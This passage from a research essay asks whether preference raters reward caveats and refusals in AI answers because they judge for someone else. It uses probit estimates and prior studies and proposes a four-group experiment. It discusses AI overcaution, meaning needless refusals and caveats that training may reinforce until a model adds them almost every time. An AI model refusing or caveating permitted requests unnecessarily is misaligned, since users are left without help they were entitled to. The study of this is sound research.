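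Most raters probably see the warning as the safe choice, whatever its real effect. An experimenter could check this assumption by asking raters which answer they think is safer for the reader.

### How much of the gap the explanation could cover

The pooled effect for medical choices is −0.27 when each study can contribute several results. To translate it into votes, suppose that a person comparing two answers leans toward the one with the caveat by an amount m, and that each judgment adds random noise with a standard deviation of one. The person picks the caveat if the total is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(m), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. If people are evenly split when they judge for themselves, m is 0. If judging for someone else adds 0.27, the caveat's share rises to Φ(0.27), or about 61%. (The conversion from odds used earlier gives 62%.)

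The formula can also be used to calculate m from a share of votes. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 14% of the user votes that had a winner (8 of every 59), which gives m = −1.1. With GPT-4o as the judge, they won 38% (31 of every 81), which gives m = −0.3. The gap is about 0.8. Adding 0.27, the self-other difference for medical decisions, to the users' figure would raise the refusals' share only from 14% to 20%.

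GPT-4o is only a stand-in for a cautious evaluator, but Movva and colleagues provide figures for people on both sides of the comparison. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points in the Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. If the answers are otherwise evenly matched, refusals win about 34% of comparisons in the Arena and 57% in HH-RLHF, a gap of about 0.6 on the probit scale. But the prompts differ, and many HH-RLHF workers had to pick the *more harmful* reply, so choosing for others may have contributed nothing to that gap.

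No comparable figure exists for raters' view of caveats. The best available benchmark is an even split, because raters who reward caveats must pick them at least half the time. Arena users gave ethical caveats an adjusted share of about 37%, which is 0.33 below even.

| Comparison | Gap | Covered by a shift of 0.27 | Covered by a shift of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals, users and GPT-4o | 0.80 | 34% | 24% |
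| Refusals, Arena visitors and HH-RLHF workers | 0.58 | 47% | 34% |
| Ethical caveats, users and an even split | 0.33 | 81% | 58% |

(The smaller shift is the medical effect after the correction for missing studies.)

Self-other differences in risk-taking are much too small to explain the gap over refusals, but they could explain most of a gap over caveats. Even then, if users prefer the answer with caveats 37% of the time, a shift of 0.27 raises the figure for raters to only about 48%, so raters would still slightly prefer the plain answer. The effect would matter most for caveats that users barely mind, because if raters prefer the answer with caveats 61% of the time, training can produce a model that adds them almost every time.

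These order-of-magnitude estimates assume that raters and users otherwise have the same tastes, that their judgments are equally noisy, and that a shift measured on treatments applies to text. If the noise in ratings is twice as large, the shift shrinks to 0.135 and moves an even split only to 55%. The medical figure is also a high estimate for refusals, since most refused prompts had nothing to do with health. An effect of 0.7, as Polman and Wu report for high-stakes scenarios, would account for nearly the whole gap between users and GPT-4o, but Mayiwar's later experiments found no effect close to that size.

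### What the explanation predicts

If the explanation is right, people should pick a warning about health or physical safety more often when they judge an answer for someone else than when they will use it themselves. If they pick the warning half the time for themselves, an effect as large as the medical one would raise that share by about 11 percentage points when they judge for someone else.

Relationship advice should show the opposite pattern to medical advice. The interpersonal effect (0.55) is about twice as large as the medical one, so if people split evenly over a warning about texting an ex when judging for themselves, only about 29% should favor it when judging for someone else. The 0.55 comes from choices for friends, and the effect may be smaller for strangers. This is the most useful prediction because it differs from those of the rival accounts. A rater who treats warnings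 as signs of care, or who likes longer answers, should reward warnings on both subjects. For small sums of money, such as the price of an extended warranty on a toaster, the explanation predicts almost no difference between judging for oneself and for someone else.

Raters should also become less keen on health warnings when they judge answers to their own questions, provided that they really want the answers.

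If raters expect reviewers to punish missing warnings, they should reward caution about health more when their ratings are reviewed. But review needn't increase caution on every topic. If raters conform to what people approve of, being reviewed should make them more likely to favour caveats about painkillers and less likely to favour caveats about dating.

### Comparisons between askers and other judges

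No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's preference for caveats in AI answers depends on whose question they are judging or on whether anyone reviews their choices. Several studies do compare people who only read a question or conversation with people who asked the question or took part in the conversation.

The study closest in design is *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013). Over 19 weeks, paid assessors submitted 23,530 searches they had made for their own reasons. In six experiments, assessors compared two sets of ten results for a search. Each search went to the assessor who had submitted it and to five others chosen at random. All six were told to pick the set they would prefer if they were the user, and nothing on the screen marked a search as their own.

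In five of the experiments, the researchers made one set worse, for example by dropping a word from the search, so they knew which set was better on average. They scored each judgment +1 for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. Owners scored higher than other assessors in all five, by 0.003 to 0.049, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The largest difference equals about 2.5 percentage points in the win rate, if a tie counts as half a win.

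The sixth experiment resembles the supposed gap between raters and users. Google tested a real change to its search algorithm. Earlier assessors had disliked the change, but live traffic data looked much more neutral. Assessors judging results for their own searches were also close to neutral, while other assessors were again negative. So paid assessors can diverge from users, and asking them about their own searches can bring their judgments closer to users', even when nobody is protecting anyone from a risk.

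Chouldechova and Mease attribute the owners' advantage to background knowledge. Their design supports this, because both groups imagined being the user and differed mainly in what they knew about the search. The study suggests that knowledge alone produces a modest gap, well short of the 11 points expected from the medical effect. But knowing whether your kidneys are healthy may matter much more to a judgment about painkillers than background knowledge does to most searches.

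*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared the two perspectives on chatbots. In an earlier project, people had role-played emotional situations with four chatbots and rated the conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu paid other workers to read and rate the same conversations. Both groups gave the four chatbots similar average scores, but the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. GPT-4's ratings matched the participants' more closely, with a correlation of 0.58.

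Much of that mismatch is probably noise, because the readers barely agreed with each other (0.11 for the overall rating, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If Svikhnushina and Pu averaged three readers per conversation, agreement that low would limit the correlation to roughly 0.5, even if readers and participants wanted the same things. We also can't tell from a correlation whether readers were more cautious than participants, and none of the ratings concerned warnings.

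*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) is more informative about why the two groups disagree. It examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and an outside reader's differed by at least two points. Users were often unhappy with answers that were too long or too short, and outside readers didn't notice that some answers were impolite or out of date. If outside readers also notice less of the annoyance of a long answer, they would count only part of the effort of reading it, so k would be below 1.

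Outside judges seem to miss detail in other settings too. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), a method for designing simulated therapy patients showed a smaller effect when other counsellors rated the patients than when the patients' creators did. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) reports that people who had to infer someone else's preferences often got them wrong, which is a problem for asking raters to predict what the user would pick. Neither result shows that outsiders lean towards caution.

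Researchers could roughly test the explanation with Community Alignment, a dataset that has both ready-made prompts and prompts that raters wrote. If concern for others makes raters cautious, their preference for cautious recommendations might be stronger on the ready-made prompts. However, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, a language model drafted the candidates for those prompts, so no real person was waiting for an answer. The two sets of prompts may also cover different subjects. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) avoids that problem by having users and outside readers answer the same questions about the same conversations, but it concerns conversational style rather than caution.

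### An experiment with four groups

A proper test would cross the person's role with review:

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| **Own use** | Judges answers to their own questions, anonymously and for fixed pay | Same, but a supervisor checks some choices |
| **Another's use** | Judges answers to someone else's questions, anonymously and for fixed pay | Same, but a supervisor checks some choices |

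Each participant in the own-use groups would supply health and safety questions they want answered, plus some about relationships. Each participant in the other two groups would receive the questions of one own-use participant, along with any relevant facts about that person, such as age, illnesses and current medicines. This pairing would keep the mix of questions and the available information the same in both roles, so neither could explain a difference between the roles.

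The choices should have consequences. For each question, a random draw could decide whether the asker receives the answer they picked or the one their counterpart picked. A pharmacist or doctor would have to screen the health questions first, because it would be wrong to withhold a warning from someone who needs it.

The two answers to each question should be identical except that one includes a caveat. Researchers would have to add the caveats, since such pairs rarely occur naturally. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in just 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, though they didn't count referrals. In some control pairs, the added text should be a harmless fact as long as the caveat. If people pick the longer answer equally often in both kinds of pair, they are rewarding length.

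In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each participant judged nine comparisons, two of which were check questions with known answers, and the researchers could pay bonuses for good performance. A test of caveats could use the same design, but its check questions should be about plain factual errors. If the approved answer to a check question contained a warning, participants could learn to reward warnings, and the experiment would then measure how well they follow a rule.

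The wording of the roles could also affect the result. In a survey of 15 people described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, rewording a request without changing its meaning shifted average ratings by 17.7 points out of 100 across two examples. Researchers should write several versions of each role's instructions and check that the result holds across them.

Separate groups are safer for the main test. Having everyone judge in both roles would be cheaper, but participants might guess the purpose and exaggerate the difference. Batteux and colleagues found a somewhat larger self-other difference in medical decisions when the same people chose for themselves and others (−0.310) than when separate groups did (−0.228). A smaller follow-up could repeat some comparisons in both roles to find out how settled people's views are. It should include weak preferences, unlike *Memory-Aware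 Reward Modeling*, which tested its models only on choices that people had called "much better".

### How many raters it would take

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To tell a share s₁ from a share s₂, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²

independent judgments. For 50% against 61% (60.6% before rounding), n is about 340.

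Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people like warnings more than others do. Suppose the intraclass correlation, the proportion of the variation that comes from such stable differences between people, is 0.1. With 20 judgments per person, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 990 judgments, or 50 raters, per group.

| Shift | An even split becomes | Independent judgments per group | Raters per group, at 20 judgments each |
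|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 61% | 340 | 50 |
| 0.19 | 58% | 660 | 95 |
| 0.135 | 55% | 1,350 | 200 |

Finding people with 20 real questions about health and safety may be the hardest part. Chouldechova and Mease accepted at most one search per person at each of seven times. With only five judgments per person, the correlation matters less, and about 95 raters per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.27. The questions should also vary widely, because a few badly written caveats could otherwise determine the result.

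Fifty raters in each of the four groups would be enough to measure the average effect of role or of review, since each comparison is between 100 people and 100 people. But that sample would probably be too small to detect an *interaction*, which here means that review changes the size of the self-other difference. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the sampling error of all four groups. Detecting one as large as 11 points takes about twice as many raters per group as a simple comparison of two groups, which means 100 per group and 400 in all. An interaction half that size would take four times as many, or about 1,600 raters.

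The relationship questions need far fewer people. Detecting a fall from 50% to 29% takes about 80 independent judgments per group, so a small pilot could show whether the effect reverses direction.

### Which result would favour which explanation

| Result for health and safety questions | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| More caveats for another's use, with or without review | Concern for the reader, or a discount on the reader's time |
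| More caveats for another's use, but only under review | Fear of blame for what happens to someone else |
| More caveats under review, equally in both roles | Fear of the reviewer, with little thought for the reader |
| Caveats win equally often in all four groups | Warnings as signs of care, a taste for length, or another motive that doesn't depend on role |
| Caveats lose equally often in all four groups | Instructions, or differences between the raters and questions in existing datasets |

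If the own-use groups prefer answers with caveats, there may be no gap to explain, because people who intend to act on the answers would want the warnings too. This result would count against both the common complaint about caveats and the proposed explanation for them.

People might judge differently for a stranger than for themselves because they give extra weight to the stranger's losses, or because they discount the time the stranger spends reading the warning. Doubling the warning's length could help distinguish these explanations. The extra length should put people off less when they judge for a stranger if they discount the stranger's time, but about equally in both roles if they only give extra weight to the stranger's losses. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks to measure how annoying the warning becomes when it's repeated daily.
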